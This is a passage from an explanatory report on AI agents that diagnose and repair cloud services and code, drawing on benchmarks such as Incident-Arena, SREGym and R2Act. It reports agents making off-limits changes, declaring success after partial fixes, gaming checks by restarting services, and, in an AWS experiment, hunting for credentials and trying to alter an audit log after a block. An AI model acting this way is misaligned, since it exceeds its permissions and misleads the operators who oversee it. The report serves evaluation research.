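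On Cloud-OpsBench, the agent chooses from twelve diagnostic tools and may take up to twenty steps. Wang and colleagues tested eleven models, which on average named both the component and the fault type correctly in 59% of cases on Online Boutique and 49% on TrainTicket. The best scores were 78% on Online Boutique, by GLM-5.1, and 68% on TrainTicket, by GPT-5. Scores dropped steeply on faults that leave no obvious message. GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy TrainTicket cases, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, in which the researchers had overloaded a processor or disturbed the network while every service appeared healthy. On Online Boutique, the hard group includes memory leaks and other code defects, and the payment incident would belong in it. The best model solved 58% of that group.

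ORCA-bench also tests whether an agent can recognise that nothing is wrong. Its 195 controls, which make up 18% of the tasks, contain no fault, and an agent fails them if it names a cause. According to Fu and colleagues, the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. On a live system, such a report could lead someone to roll back a release that was working.

ITBench-AA grew out of IBM's *ITBench* (2025), in which agents resolved 11.4% of reliability scenarios. That figure is not comparable with the newer ones because the original scenarios included repairs as well as diagnosis. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *ITBench-AA* (2026), reports that every frontier model scored below 50%. TokenFeed's *AI Can't Fix Your Kubernetes Cluster Yet*, a secondary summary, gives 47% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 46% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task, while Gemini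 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 and scored only 30%. According to ConfigDeck's *ITBench-AA*, an answer earns credit only if it includes every true root cause, and also naming components that weren't at fault lowers the score.

Newer models than these are now on sale, so the figures for all four benchmarks may understate what a current agent can do.

### Right answers without evidence

An agent can name the right cause without having checked it. To measure this, Wang and colleagues recorded which facts an investigation needs in order to support each diagnosis. In one case, the currency service of Online Boutique had stopped working because of its labels. Kubernetes sends a service's traffic to pods whose labels match a list called a selector. This selector required two labels, and the pods had only one of them, so no pod received any traffic. The evidence is complete when the agent's results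 satisfy

M<sub>1</sub> and [M<sub>4</sub> or (M<sub>2</sub> and M<sub>3</sub>)]

Here M<sub>1</sub> is the fact that the service has no pods behind it, M<sub>2</sub> is the content of the selector, and M<sub>3</sub> is the pods' actual labels. M<sub>4</sub> is the application's configuration file, which contains both the selector and the labels, so an agent that reads it can skip checking them separately.

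The evidence closure rate is the share of investigations that satisfy their formula. It counts only what the agent retrieved through its tools, whatever the agent wrote about its reasoning and whether or not its answer was right. On Online Boutique, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.68 and a closure rate of 0.39. In 33.1% of all cases it gave the right answer on incomplete evidence, which is about half of its right answers. The opposite, complete evidence followed by a wrong answer, happened in 3.9%. (*Incident-Arena* cites an accuracy of 0.76 and a closure rate of 0.38 for this benchmark, but no model in Wang and colleagues' results has that pair of scores.)

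The formulas might have missed valid ways of reaching the answer, so Wang and colleagues checked 100 of these investigations by hand. Only 5% had established the cause by a route the formula didn't allow for. In 73%, the agent had stopped at a revealing log message or event without tracing it to its source. In the other 22%, it had guessed while other causes were still possible. One agent correctly blamed a delay in the product catalogue's code after seeing response times jump from 2 milliseconds to about 4 seconds. It never opened the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds.

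OpenRCA 2.0, a successor to the original OpenRCA benchmark, adds the steps by which each fault spread. According to *DataTrace* (2026), its results show that a large share of correct answers were not grounded in those steps. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), Riddell, Riddell and colleagues tested six models on OpenRCA and another dataset and sorted the models' errors into 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Some of these failures predict whether the final answer is correct, so a program that looks for them could flag doubtful diagnoses before anyone acts on them.

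The missing evidence matters most to the person who has to approve or defend an action. Suppose an agent recommends rolling back the payment release because new releases often cause latency. The engineer on call would get the same recommendation if the database were at fault, so it does little to help her decide. If the agent instead reports that memory rose on every copy of version 2.8.0 and stayed flat on 2.7.4, she can check both facts in a minute, and so can whoever reviews the incident later.

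An unverified diagnosis may also lack information needed for the repair. In a TrainTicket case, an agent correctly concluded that a service was using the wrong port to reach its database. It had confirmed that port 34001 refused connections but never looked up the database's actual port, 3306, so it had no basis for correcting the setting. Even a fully supported diagnosis can lead to the wrong repair.

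Not every incident needs a standard as strict as closure. A distinctive log message is often a reliable sign of a particular fault, and an engineer may sensibly roll back a release on that basis if the rollback is easy to undo. Complete evidence matters more when the action could lose data or interrupt other services.

The harness strongly affects how much evidence an agent collects. Wang and colleagues ran the same model, GLM-5.1, in a simple loop and in Codex, a harness designed for coding. Codex raised closure from 0.68 to 0.83 and accuracy from 0.81 to 0.86 on Online Boutique, and raised closure from 0.38 to 0.81 and accuracy from 0.55 to 0.67 on TrainTicket. It used 2.3 times as many tokens per case as the simple loop on Online Boutique. Using more tokens did not always help, since OpenCode, another coding harness, used far more than Codex on TrainTicket and did worse on both measures.

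### What recorded incidents leave out

Recorded incidents let researchers give every agent exactly the same evidence. On a live test system, the same injected fault may be mild in one run and severe in the next, so a difference in scores may be unrelated to the agents. But Zhao and colleagues, who grade evidence by how closely the test resembles real operations, note that replaying past incidents "retains hindsight".

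The agent is given some of that hindsight. In OpenRCA, it receives the correct half-hour of telemetry, and Gopal and Krishnan's version also receives the number of root causes. An engineer who gets the payment alert knows neither. She may be looking at two unrelated faults, or at the late effects of a change made the day before. Her data is also still arriving, and ten minutes of rising memory use are harder to interpret than a complete recording that includes the crash.

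The selection of cases also makes the tests easier. Wang and colleagues kept a case only if the recording contained all the evidence needed to diagnose it, and they rejected 46 of 800 candidate faults for producing no stable or diagnosable symptoms. Real systems often store traces for only a sample of requests, average metrics over time, lose logs when a machine fails, and run on clocks that disagree. If the payment service keeps a trace for one request in a thousand, the most useful query in the earlier example may return nothing. A good agent would then say that it cannot tell, but most of these benchmarks don't reward that answer.

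An agent also can't experiment on a recording. On a live system, with permission, it could return one copy of the payment program to version 2.7.4 and watch whether its memory use levels off. That would test the hypothesis directly, at some risk to customers. With a recording, the agent can only look for a comparison that happened by chance. The same limit applies in ITBench-AA, where the agent works from offline snapshots, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, although the launch announcement refers to diagnosing live systems.

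The best method on average may not be the best for a particular system. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, ran 16 methods that don't use language models on 11 systems. For each pair of published methods, they compared one method's average lead over the other with the lead's spread, or how much it varied from system to system. Of the 15 leads larger than their spread, 14 held on every system, while six of the eight leads smaller than their spread reversed on at least one. Leaderboards usually show the average but not the spread.

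They also found errors that the scores would not show. After an update to a software library, one method failed on every case in a check. It returned its input columns in their original order, and the scoring program accepted this as a ranking of suspected causes.

The ranking of language model agents can also reverse from one system to another. On Cloud-OpsBench, GLM-5.1 beat GPT-5 by 10 percentage points on Online Boutique and lost to it by 15 on TrainTicket. Averaging the two gives GPT-5 a lead of 2.5 points, which would mislead anyone running a system like Online Boutique.

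A company choosing an agent learns more by testing it on the company's own past incidents than by comparing small differences in leaderboard scores. Datadog, which sells monitoring software and an agent called Bits AI SRE, says it does this with incidents from hundreds of its internal teams. Engineers label the cause, the agent investigates the archived telemetry, and a language model grades its conclusion, with grades adjusted to match human judgement. Such a test still benefits from hindsight, but it uses the services, logs and naming habits that the agent will have to handle.

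## Repairing a running service

Suppose an agent has correctly traced the slow checkout to version 2.8.0 of the payment program. It still has to choose an action, apply it to the right part of the system, and confirm that customers can pay again. Most repairs of a running service use one or more of the six actions in this table.

| Action | Effect in the payment incident | What is still wrong afterwards |
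|---|---|---|
| Restart | Empties the cache, so payments speed up | The cache starts to fill again |
| Scale | Adds copies of 2.8.0 to share the load | Every copy has a growing cache |
| Reroute | Sends payment calls to copies that still run 2.7.4 | Those copies may not have room for all the traffic |
| Change a setting | Makes checkout retry less often, or gives each copy more memory | The cache still grows, so the slowdown returns later |
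| Roll back | Replaces 2.8.0 with 2.7.4 | Calls are still queued, and some customers may have paid twice |
| Clear damaged data | Works through the queue and refunds double payments | New damage keeps arriving if 2.8.0 is still running |

A slow call may succeed after checkout has given up on it, and the retry then charges the customer a second time. No single action in the table fixes everything, so a good repair would roll back the release first and then deal with the queue and the refunds.

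### A restart that only quiets the alarm

Restarting the payment program is quick and doesn't require knowing the cause. In the earlier example, memory on each copy grew from 1.1 to 3.7 gigabytes in an hour. Suppose payments become slow enough to set off the alert when a copy passes 3 gigabytes. A restart returns memory to 1.1 gigabytes, and if it grows at the same rate, the alert won't go off again for about 44 minutes. Memory use would reveal the fault much sooner, because five minutes after the restart each copy already uses about 1.3 gigabytes, while a healthy copy levels off at 1.2.

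An agent could restart the program every 40 minutes and keep the alert from firing for days. Each restart might interrupt payments in progress, and the faulty release would stay in use. Engineers sometimes accept such a stopgap overnight, for example when the older version can't read the current database. The agent should still report the restarts as a mitigation rather than a fix.

Agents often restart services. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) analysed the commands that agents used to change a test system. For the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, between 29% and 40% of these commands restarted a deployed service.

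### Choosing an action after a correct diagnosis

*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark called R2Act to test whether agents that can identify the cause of a failure can also choose the right repair. The researchers injected eight kinds of fault into six services of the Online Boutique demonstration shop, including its payment service, and kept 302 incidents with complete recordings. For each incident, a model had to name the faulty service and the type of fault, then propose a recovery plan. Each plan consisted of an operation, a target, and any details the operation needed, such as a new memory limit. The researchers listed the plans that would repair each incident and counted only those as valid.

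Five models also received retrieved reference material. They named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but gave a valid plan in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a model identified both the service and the fault type correctly, its plan was invalid in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 59.1% to 75.3% without the retrieved material.

For the best performer, a GLM model, the share of incidents with a valid plan works out as

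0.997 × 0.605 = 0.603

where 0.997 is the share it diagnosed correctly and 0.605 is the share of those for which it gave a valid plan. Better diagnosis could therefore add almost nothing. The researchers also tried a fixed table that assigns one action to each type of fault. Given the true diagnosis every time, it chose a valid action in 59.9% of incidents, so the best model did about as well as a simple lookup.

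About 68% of the invalid plans used the wrong operation, and another 30% used a plausible operation but were incomplete or malformed. Only about 1% named the wrong target. A typical error was to restart a service that could not look up another service's address, even though the lookup would still fail after the restart.

These address faults make up 96 of the 302 incidents, and none of the five models gave a valid plan for any of them. Qi and colleagues report that the plans often left out the dependency to be repaired. Without those 96 incidents, the GLM model's share of valid plans would be about 88%. Some of these failures may be easy to fix, because a harness could reject a plan with a missing field and let the model retry.

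For memory faults, which are closer to the payment incident, the models' plans were valid in 29% to 65% of cases. The usual valid action was to raise the memory limit, which would only delay the problem in the payment program because its cache has no limit. To choose a repair, the agent therefore has to know what is using the memory as well as the label "memory pressure".

Qi and colleagues checked their list of valid plans by injecting the faults again and carrying out the plans of one model, Qwen. All 146 of its valid plans restored the service within 75 seconds. They counted a recovery only if the plan was also on their list, so the reported total doesn't show how many of the other 156 plans would have worked.

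An earlier test, *MicroRemed* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), scored only the repair. It told nine models which service had failed and how, and each model wrote a script of administrative steps that the test system then ran. Qwen3-Plus had the best overall result, 38.94%, in a version that let the model query the running system and try once more after a failure. It scored 30.29% when it had to write the script in one go. The difference suggests that information from the running system helps an agent write a repair even when it already has the diagnosis. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

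### Trying again on a live system

The benchmark by Clark and colleagues lets an agent see the result of its action and try something else. It contains 90 problems on live Kubernetes systems, with faults in applications, settings, operating systems and disks. The agent submits a diagnosis, then repairs the system without being told whether the diagnosis was right. A program checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

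Repairs succeeded in 40.4% to 78.5% of runs, depending on the agent, its model and the conditions. After a correct diagnosis, they succeeded in 68% to 89%. This is well above the share of valid plans in R2Act. The chance to retry may explain part of the difference, but the two tests also used different faults and models.

Agents repaired the system in 22% to 62% of the runs in which their diagnosis was wrong. Sometimes they recognised a symptom and applied a common remedy that happened to work. At other times they noticed that the failure persisted and formed a new hypothesis. Stratus, an agent built for operations work, averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its harness undoes each failed attempt before the next one starts.

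In some runs, the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances, such as a program that crashed and recovered by itself. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired the system in 61.1% of these runs, compared with 78.5% without the disturbances. Claude Code's repair rate hardly changed, but its diagnoses got worse.

Agents often fixed the first odd thing they found. In one problem, the website's front end lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus once found a low memory limit on a different service and raised it, which didn't help customers. In the payment incident, an agent might similarly fix an old disk space warning while payments keep failing.

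A repair can also fail because the overload has begun to sustain itself. Suppose the payment service can handle 1,000 calls a second and customers generate 600. If every call times out and checkout retries it twice, the service receives 1,800 calls a second. It stays overloaded even after a rollback to 2.7.4, because the retries alone exceed its capacity. Engineers call this a metastable failure. Someone has to reduce the retries or block part of the traffic until the service catches up.

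Clark and colleagues created a metastable failure in a demonstration hotel-booking system by setting a 50-millisecond timeout, allowing up to 30 retries and briefly restricting processor time. Across all their metastable problems, agents usually found the faulty application setting, but none identified how it interacted with the system's limited resources. Some still repaired the system by correcting the setting and then restarting the services to clear the built-up traffic. The restart helps because the condition that would bring the overload back is already gone.

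Scores were much lower on these harder kinds of failure. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 63.7% of runs on problems taken from older benchmarks, but in 17.9% of runs on the kinds of failure new to this benchmark. Claude Code's success rate fell from 60.8% to 28.2%. The new group has only 13 problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Newer models might do better than those tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5.

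DBA-Bench, a benchmark of 106 diagnosis and repair tasks on live PostgreSQL databases, includes a human comparison, which the scores above lack. Fu and colleagues report that human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its scenarios, while the best automated method repaired 17.9%. Databases may be especially hard for agents because a careless repair can destroy data that a restart won't restore. *DiagDBench* (2026), a newer database benchmark with 454 expert-annotated test cases, also found persistent limits in several agents.

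### Repairs under continuing traffic

*Incident-Arena*, by Fu and colleagues, has the strictest definition of a repair among these tests, and it covers several of the strongest models on sale in autumn 2026. It has 20 tasks on three applications under steady load. Thirteen tasks use a workplace chat system modelled on Slack, six use the business software Frappe ERP, and one uses Saleor, an online shop. The faults include connection limits set too low, missing database permissions, and a maintenance job that collides with normal traffic. The agent has one hour and limited permissions.

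The agent must then pass two sets of checks. The outcome gate measures the share of successful requests, the latency and the error rate for three minutes while new traffic arrives. The safety gate restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger to test whether the repair lasts. It also checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed.

The researchers tested ten models, each in a coding harness, with three runs at every available level of reasoning effort, for a total of 3,000 trials. The best configuration passed 64.3%, according to the paper's abstract. The conclusion gives 65%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, but a chart of individual tasks gives 60.0% for the same setting. Averaged over all reasoning levels, GPT-6 Astra passed 59.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54.0%, and the lowest scorer, Muse Spark 1.3, passed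 25.6%.

These differences don't support a precise ranking. With only twenty tasks, the 95% interval runs from 43.0% to 74.3% for GPT-6 Astra and from 38.7% to 69.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. Three runs per setting are also too few to show how reliably an agent handles any one task. Pass rates for single tasks, across all models, ranged from 1.3% to 76.7%, so a different set of tasks could change the totals a lot.

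The researchers also planted every fault, so each task has a known fix that the agent has permission to make. A real incident may need access the agent lacks, or a repair nobody has worked out.

### How the repairs failed

The table shows how many failed trials fit each description. Many trials fit more than one, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| What went wrong | Failed trials | Common form |
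|---|---|---|
| The agent never said it had finished | 317 | It ran out of time or steps |
| The agent changed something off limits | 448 | It altered a setting in an unrelated part of the system |
| The fault or its damage was still there | 809 | A connection limit was still too low, or duplicate records remained |
| The repair did not last | 782 | A restart or the next trigger undid it |
| The agent stopped before the service recovered | 756 | Latency or errors were still out of bounds |

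Fu and colleagues count 1,948 failures in this analysis, but their results for the two gates include 1,139 passes in 3,000 trials, which would leave 1,861 failures. The discrepancy is too small to affect the general pattern.

Few of the off-limits changes were close to being allowed. Of the 439 for which the researchers had a detailed record, 261 affected a different subsystem from the one at fault. In another 57, the agent changed the right setting but exceeded its allowed range, for instance by raising a connection limit so far that the database could be overwhelmed. Such a change might resolve the current incident but cause another one later.

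Partial repairs were another large source of failure. Twelve of the tasks had more than one fault. Agents applied only part of the fix in 595 attempts at these tasks, and just 15 of those attempts passed. The agent still declared the work complete in 549 of the 595. Finding one fault seems to have made the agents less likely to look for another.

The models also failed in different ways. In between a quarter and a third of their failures, the two GPT-6 models never declared the trial finished. A similar share of the failures of Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.7 and two other models came from changes they weren't allowed to make. The researchers tested each model in only one harness, so the harness may have caused some of these differences. Tighter permissions would help with the forbidden changes, and a visible clock might help an agent that runs out of time.

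### The right fix followed by the wrong ending

The agents usually found part of the answer quickly, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. Of 2,967 trials with a usable record of actions, 1,638 (55%) included every action in the reference fix, which is the solution the task's designers had prepared. Only 966 of those (59%) passed. If all 1,638 had passed, the overall pass rate in these records would have risen from about 35% to 58%.

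In 340 of the 672 failures that followed a complete fix, the agent failed only the outcome gate. Sometimes the agent had stopped while a queue was still draining or a service was still restarting. More often, the fault had already caused damage such as duplicate records or a large backlog, and most of these systems did not return to normal during the three-minute check.

A scripted version of the reference fix passed every task, so these actions could be enough. The script may have done better because it acted at once, before much damage had built up, but Fu and colleagues did not test this.

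Nearly all the other failures after a complete fix, 329 of them, came from the safety gate. In 145 trials, the agent moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time. In 38, it corrected the size of a database connection pool and then raised it past the limit. An engineer watching the payment service recover could make the same kind of mistake by adjusting the retry settings while the queue was already draining.

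Agents that made no further change after the full fix passed 69.6% of the time, and those that made one passed 53.0%. The time they took to finish shows an even larger difference:

| Time from last correct action to declaring success | Trials | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 minutes | 441 | 71.7% |
| 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
| 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |

This can be consistent with the finding that agents stop too early. An agent that sees a clean recovery has little reason to continue, while one that sees lingering errors may keep searching and changing things. Task difficulty doesn't explain the pattern, because quick finishers also did better within eleven of the twelve tasks that had enough trials for a comparison. Some runs of the same task may still have gone worse from the start, so the figures don't show that waiting does harm. Fu and colleagues recommend that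 agents verify the service under load and otherwise leave a working fix alone, which fits both findings.

### More reasoning at a higher price

Eight of the ten models had the same five settings for how much they reason before acting, with 480 trials at each setting. From the lowest setting to the highest, the pass rate rose from 39.2% to 43.8%, and the average cost of a trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The cost per successful repair therefore roughly doubled, from $3.72 to $7.72.

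The improvement could be zero, since its interval runs from a loss of 4.8 percentage points to a gain of 13.8. Results improved by 9.7 points on tasks with several faults but worsened by 3.1 on tasks with a single fault. The extra four dollars per success would hardly matter to a shop that can't take payments. But agents still declared success as soon as the alarm stopped, even with longer reasoning.

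### Checks that overstate success

Some benchmarks accept a repair on much weaker evidence. According to Fu and colleagues, AIOpsLab, an earlier live benchmark, passes a repair if every service is up afterwards. The payment incident would pass that check without any repair, because every copy of the payment program was running throughout.

The original ITBench counts a scenario as repaired when its alert clears. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that only restarts programs can clear the alert in eight of the benchmark's 18 repair problems without removing the defect. An agent could therefore score 44% on those 18 problems without diagnosing any of the faults.

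MicroRemed uses a different narrow check. When Zhang and colleagues put stress on a service's processor, the check measures only that service's processor use. They describe the check as completely accurate, and it may be accurate about the fault they injected. But a script that shut the service down would also reduce its processor use, and the check would not measure the effect on customers.

How faults are injected also matters. R2Act and most of MicroRemed rely on Chaos Mesh, a tool that causes problems such as lost network traffic or an overloaded processor. Clark and colleagues object that such a tool produces symptoms without an underlying defect, so the only real fix is to stop the tool. They instead introduce actual defects, such as a wrong port number, and hide the injection software from the agent.

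Agents may also try to satisfy a check without repairing the system. Fu and colleagues found signs of this in all ten models, but it is unclear how often it happens. They had four language models review the trials, and on the 2,272 trials that all four scored, the share flagged as at least suspicious ranged from 15.0% to 68.3%, depending on the reviewer. The researchers' main protection against this behavior is to hide the checks and keep them out of the agent's reach.

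### How to check a live repair

A team that lets an agent repair the payment service needs its own checks. The team can measure the healthy system first and use those measurements as limits, as Fu and colleagues did.

The service should carry normal traffic during the check. At three in the morning, version 2.8.0 might serve the few customers without trouble, and the fault would return with the morning rush. The team can wait for busier hours or generate test orders. The check also has to last long enough for the fault to reappear. Latency stays normal for about 44 minutes after a restart, so the three minutes in *Incident-Arena* would be too short to detect the payment fault from latency alone.

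A restart then tests whether the repair lasts. Suppose the agent rolled back the running copies but left version 2.8.0 in the configuration file that the deployment system reads. The service would be healthy until the next automatic deployment brought the faulty release back. The team should trigger a deployment and confirm that 2.7.4 is still running, but only after the long period of observation, because a restart empties the cache and would hide any remaining leak.

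Data has to be checked separately because a service can be fast and still have lost orders. Deleting the queue would be the quickest way to clear the payment backlog, and latency would recover at once, but the payments in the queue would be lost. Comparing orders with charges would reveal the missing payments and any customers who paid twice.

Finally, the team should compare the system's settings before and after the repair, and test the services next to the one that failed. A task in *InfraBench* (2026), based on a real incident at a university computing centre, shows why. After staff rebuilt a server, its new identity no longer matched the record in a central registry, and clients lost access. Some agents saw the status "approved" and stopped, although the old record was still in place. Others corrected the record but made a neighbouring server unreachable. The strongest attempts usually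 passed 14 of the 15 checks and failed only the one for the open-incident marker. One attempt with Grok 4.5 passed all 15, but no agent did so in all three of its attempts.

Strict checks can also reject good repairs. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 12 errors in a benchmark of scientific tasks that experts had reviewed several times, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. Fu and colleagues guard against such errors by running every task twice without a model, once with the reference fix, which must pass, and once with no action, which must fail. These runs can't show that the checks accept every other sound repair. An agent in *Incident-Arena* that restored the service through a setting outside the permitted list would fail, even if an experienced operator would approve the change.

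For the payment service, a team could try the same two tests on a copy of the system with version 2.8.0 installed. The team should also try a plain restart, which the checks must reject. If the checks accept it, the team needs to watch memory as well as latency, or watch for longer, before it lets an agent close incidents by itself.

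## Repairing and updating source code

Rolling back to version 2.7.4 lets customers pay again, but the cache in version 2.8.0 still has no limit. Until someone fixes the code, the shop has to do without the other changes in version 2.8.0. An agent can do much of the repair on a copy of the code, where a mistake harms nobody until the team releases the changed code.

### From a fault to a merged change

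A repair can start from a failing test, a crash, a report of a security hole, or a notice that a library is out of date. The agent first tries to reproduce the problem. For the payment service, it might write a test that looks up 50,000 different objects and then checks that the cache holds at most 10,000. The test fails on version 2.8.0, so the agent can use it to check whether a change fixes the fault. It finds the code that adds objects to the cache, edits it to remove old objects when the cache is full, and runs the new test along with the project's existing tests. If any test fails, the agent uses the output to revise its patch.

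When the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that people can review before merging it into the shared code. A team may also let the agent merge certain changes itself. Customers don't benefit from the patch until the team deploys a new version. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, puts the industry average for deploying a patch at 55 days. A rollback can take minutes, so code repair usually follows mitigation.

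AWS Continuum, which AWS (2026) announced in June as a restricted-access preview, confirms a security hole by building a working attack in a sandbox. It then applies a fast, reversible mitigation within limits the customer has set, and sends a lasting fix through the customer's own review and deployment process. Help Net Security's *AWS Continuum brings AI models to code vulnerability management* (2026) explains that the product starts in "learn mode", in which a person reviews its work. Customers can later switch to "enforce mode", which automates more of the fixes in categories they choose. AWS's announcement doesn't give the share of fixes that customers accepted.

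### Earlier repair programs and what engineers accept

Automated program repair is older than language models. GenProg, an early system, made many small edits to a program and kept a version that passed the tests. Other systems filled in templates, such as a missing check for an empty value. Facebook, now Meta, used such methods in SapFix, one of the industrial systems cited in *A Survey on Automated Program Repair Techniques* (2023). SapFix proposed fixes for crashes, and an engineer decided whether to accept them. On ordinary bugs, these methods rarely produced a patch. *How to Design a Program Repair Bot?* (Urli and Seinturier, 2018) describes Repairnator, which watched open-source projects for test failures and ran three repair programs on the bugs it could reproduce. It processed 11,523 test failures in 1,609 projects and produced patches for 15 bugs.

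Agents built on language models do much better. Meta's engineers described one in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025). It starts from a failing test, edits the code, and revises its patch using the results of further tests and automatic code analysis. A second model checks the patch against the company's standards before an engineer decides whether to merge it. Over three months, engineers reviewed 80% of the patches and merged 31.5% of those, or about a quarter of all patches.

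Google DeepMind's CodeMender repairs security holes. In October 2025, the company reported that open-source projects had merged 72 of its fixes over six months, and that human researchers had reviewed every patch before submitting it. Comparing this figure with Meta's would require knowing how many patches the researchers or the projects rejected.

### Outdated libraries and broken builds

Much maintenance work concerns code that somebody else wrote. A payment program may depend on dozens of libraries, and a security flaw in any of them can make the payment service vulnerable. To measure how far such problems spread, Palo Alto Networks used an automated system called NOVA to read the code of 3,915 open-source projects. Help Net Security reports that NOVA found 1,280 flaws in library packages and another 4,141 cases in which an application's code reached a flawed library. In 2,776 of those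 cases, NOVA demonstrated the flaw with a working attack launched from the application. The company hasn't named the projects, so outsiders can't check these results.

One corrected library can therefore require updates in several applications. Delaying those updates is dangerous because an attacker can compare the library's old and new versions and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. TechTarget's *AWS AI Agents hone DevSecOps chops amid GitHub troubles* describes a preview of AWS Transform, a service that finds outdated code and applies dependency patches and version updates. Katie Norton, an analyst at IDC, told TechTarget that Google Cloud, GitHub, GitLab, Datadog and others had introduced similar features for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. She said adoption of such agents was somewhere between the early-adopter and early-majority stages. According to CIOL's *AWS Reinvents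 Software Engineering With Shared AI Workspaces and Advanced Bug Detection* (2026), teams can also assign library updates as a recurring job to Shared Kiro Crew, AWS's shared workspace for coding agents.

An update can break the build, the process that turns source code into a program ready to run. If a library's new version renames a function, every call to the old name produces an error. An agent can read the errors, change the calls and rebuild until the build succeeds. Agents are well suited to this task because each attempt quickly produces fairly precise feedback.

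But a successful build is a narrow goal, and an agent may pursue it in ways nobody wanted. An automatically generated summary of an AWS keynote (MarketBeat, 2026) describes an experiment in which restrictions blocked an agent from downloading a package it needed to complete a build. The agent looked for cloud credentials and tried to alter an audit log. The restrictions blocked those actions too, according to the AWS director who described the experiment.

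### Writing a patch from telemetry

Most repair agents start with a failing test or a written description of the problem. During an incident, a team may have only telemetry, which can point to a slow service without identifying the code to change. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ORCA*, built a system to close this gap. (Despite the name, it is a repair system and not the ORCA-bench diagnosis test.)

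ORCA compares telemetry from a failing run with telemetry from a healthy run under the same workload. It then gives each method, which is a named block of code, a suspicion score:

s = f / √((f + n)(f + r))

Here f is the evidence from the failing run that points to this method, n is the evidence from the failing run that points elsewhere, and r is the evidence from the healthy run that points to this method. If 90 of 100 observations from the failing run and 10 observations from the healthy run point to the method that fills the payment cache, its score is 90/√(100 × 100), or 0.90. If the healthy run also had 90 such observations, the score would be 90/√(100 × 180), or 0.67. The formula therefore gives a lower score to a method that is always busy, which helps with the noisy components that misled agents during diagnosis.

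ORCA calculates this score separately for logs, traces and metrics, and averages the three. If the top method scores at least 0.60, a language model receives the ten most suspicious methods and writes an edit. The model must copy the text being replaced exactly, and ORCA rejects the edit if that text doesn't match the file. A separate step handles configuration files. If neither step produces a usable edit, an agent searches the code more freely. ORCA then deploys the patched system, replays the same traffic, and measures whether the abnormal telemetry has decreased.

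Gao and colleagues tested ORCA on 150 cases: 56 reproduced real incidents from four open-source projects, and 94 were variants the researchers made from nine real incidents. ORCA's patches could be applied to the code in 113 cases. They reduced the abnormal telemetry in 45 cases, including 16 where it fell below a tenth of its original level. The researchers read those 45 patches and judged that 31 addressed the fault, or about one in five of all cases. The best competing agent, mini-SWE-agent, reduced the abnormal telemetry in 23 cases and used about 25 times as many tokens as ORCA.

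The other 14 patches show the weakness of using telemetry as a test, since a patch could remove the log message that reports an error without fixing the error. Comparing a patch with the developers' fix can be too strict. Of the 31 patches that addressed the fault, 20 changed none of the files in the developers' fix. In one incident, a website's front end flooded the traces with records of file operations. The developers turned these records off in the code, while ORCA turned them off through a deployment setting.

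Replacing the language model made little difference. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, reduced the abnormal telemetry in 45 cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43. The information ORCA supplied mattered more, since successes fell from 45 to 13 when the researchers removed both the telemetry summary and the written description of the issue. Because they removed the two together, the result doesn't show how well ORCA would work from telemetry alone.

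The experiment also gave ORCA a healthy run with exactly the same workload, which a real incident doesn't provide. The payment team would have to use something like the previous day's traffic instead. Some faults also leave nothing unusual in the telemetry. A payment program that charges everyone the wrong amount could still have normal latency and error rates. In another test, the researchers injected 100 faults that made Java programs return wrong values. ORCA edited the right file in 94 cases, but only 32 of its patches could be applied and compiled, and 30 of those passed the tests.

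### Why passing tests is weak evidence

A test checks the cases its author thought of. The cache test above only counts entries, so it would accept a patch that empties the cache whenever it reaches 10,000, even though payments would slow down each time the cache refilled. It would also accept a patch that removes the oldest entry even if an unfinished payment is still using it. That payment might fail, but only when the service is busy, and the test never runs the service under load.

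SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a code repository and a written issue, then runs tests to check the agent's patch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches that the benchmark had counted as correct and found that 7.8% failed the developers' full test suite. SWE-bench had run only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so it missed damage elsewhere. A team can avoid this mistake by running every test it has, but that still wouldn't catch either of the bad cache patches, because no existing test covers them.

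Agents can also make a test pass by weakening it. ORCA checks whether a patch edits test files or removes their assertions, the statements that compare actual results with expected ones. When Gao and colleagues compared systems on injected code faults, none did this in more than one case out of a hundred, so most bad patches seem to have failed for other reasons.

A harder problem arises when the same agent writes both the patch and the test. If it assumes that emptying the cache is harmless, it has no reason to test payment speed afterwards. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that Google's reliability engineers require the agent that writes code to be strictly separate from the agent that writes its tests or reviews it. This should catch some errors, though two agents running on the same model may still misread a requirement in the same way.

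Another check is to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and examine every difference. For the cache patch, payment results should be identical and only memory use should change. This can reveal side effects that nobody wrote a test for, but only if the inputs trigger them.

### What a formal specification adds

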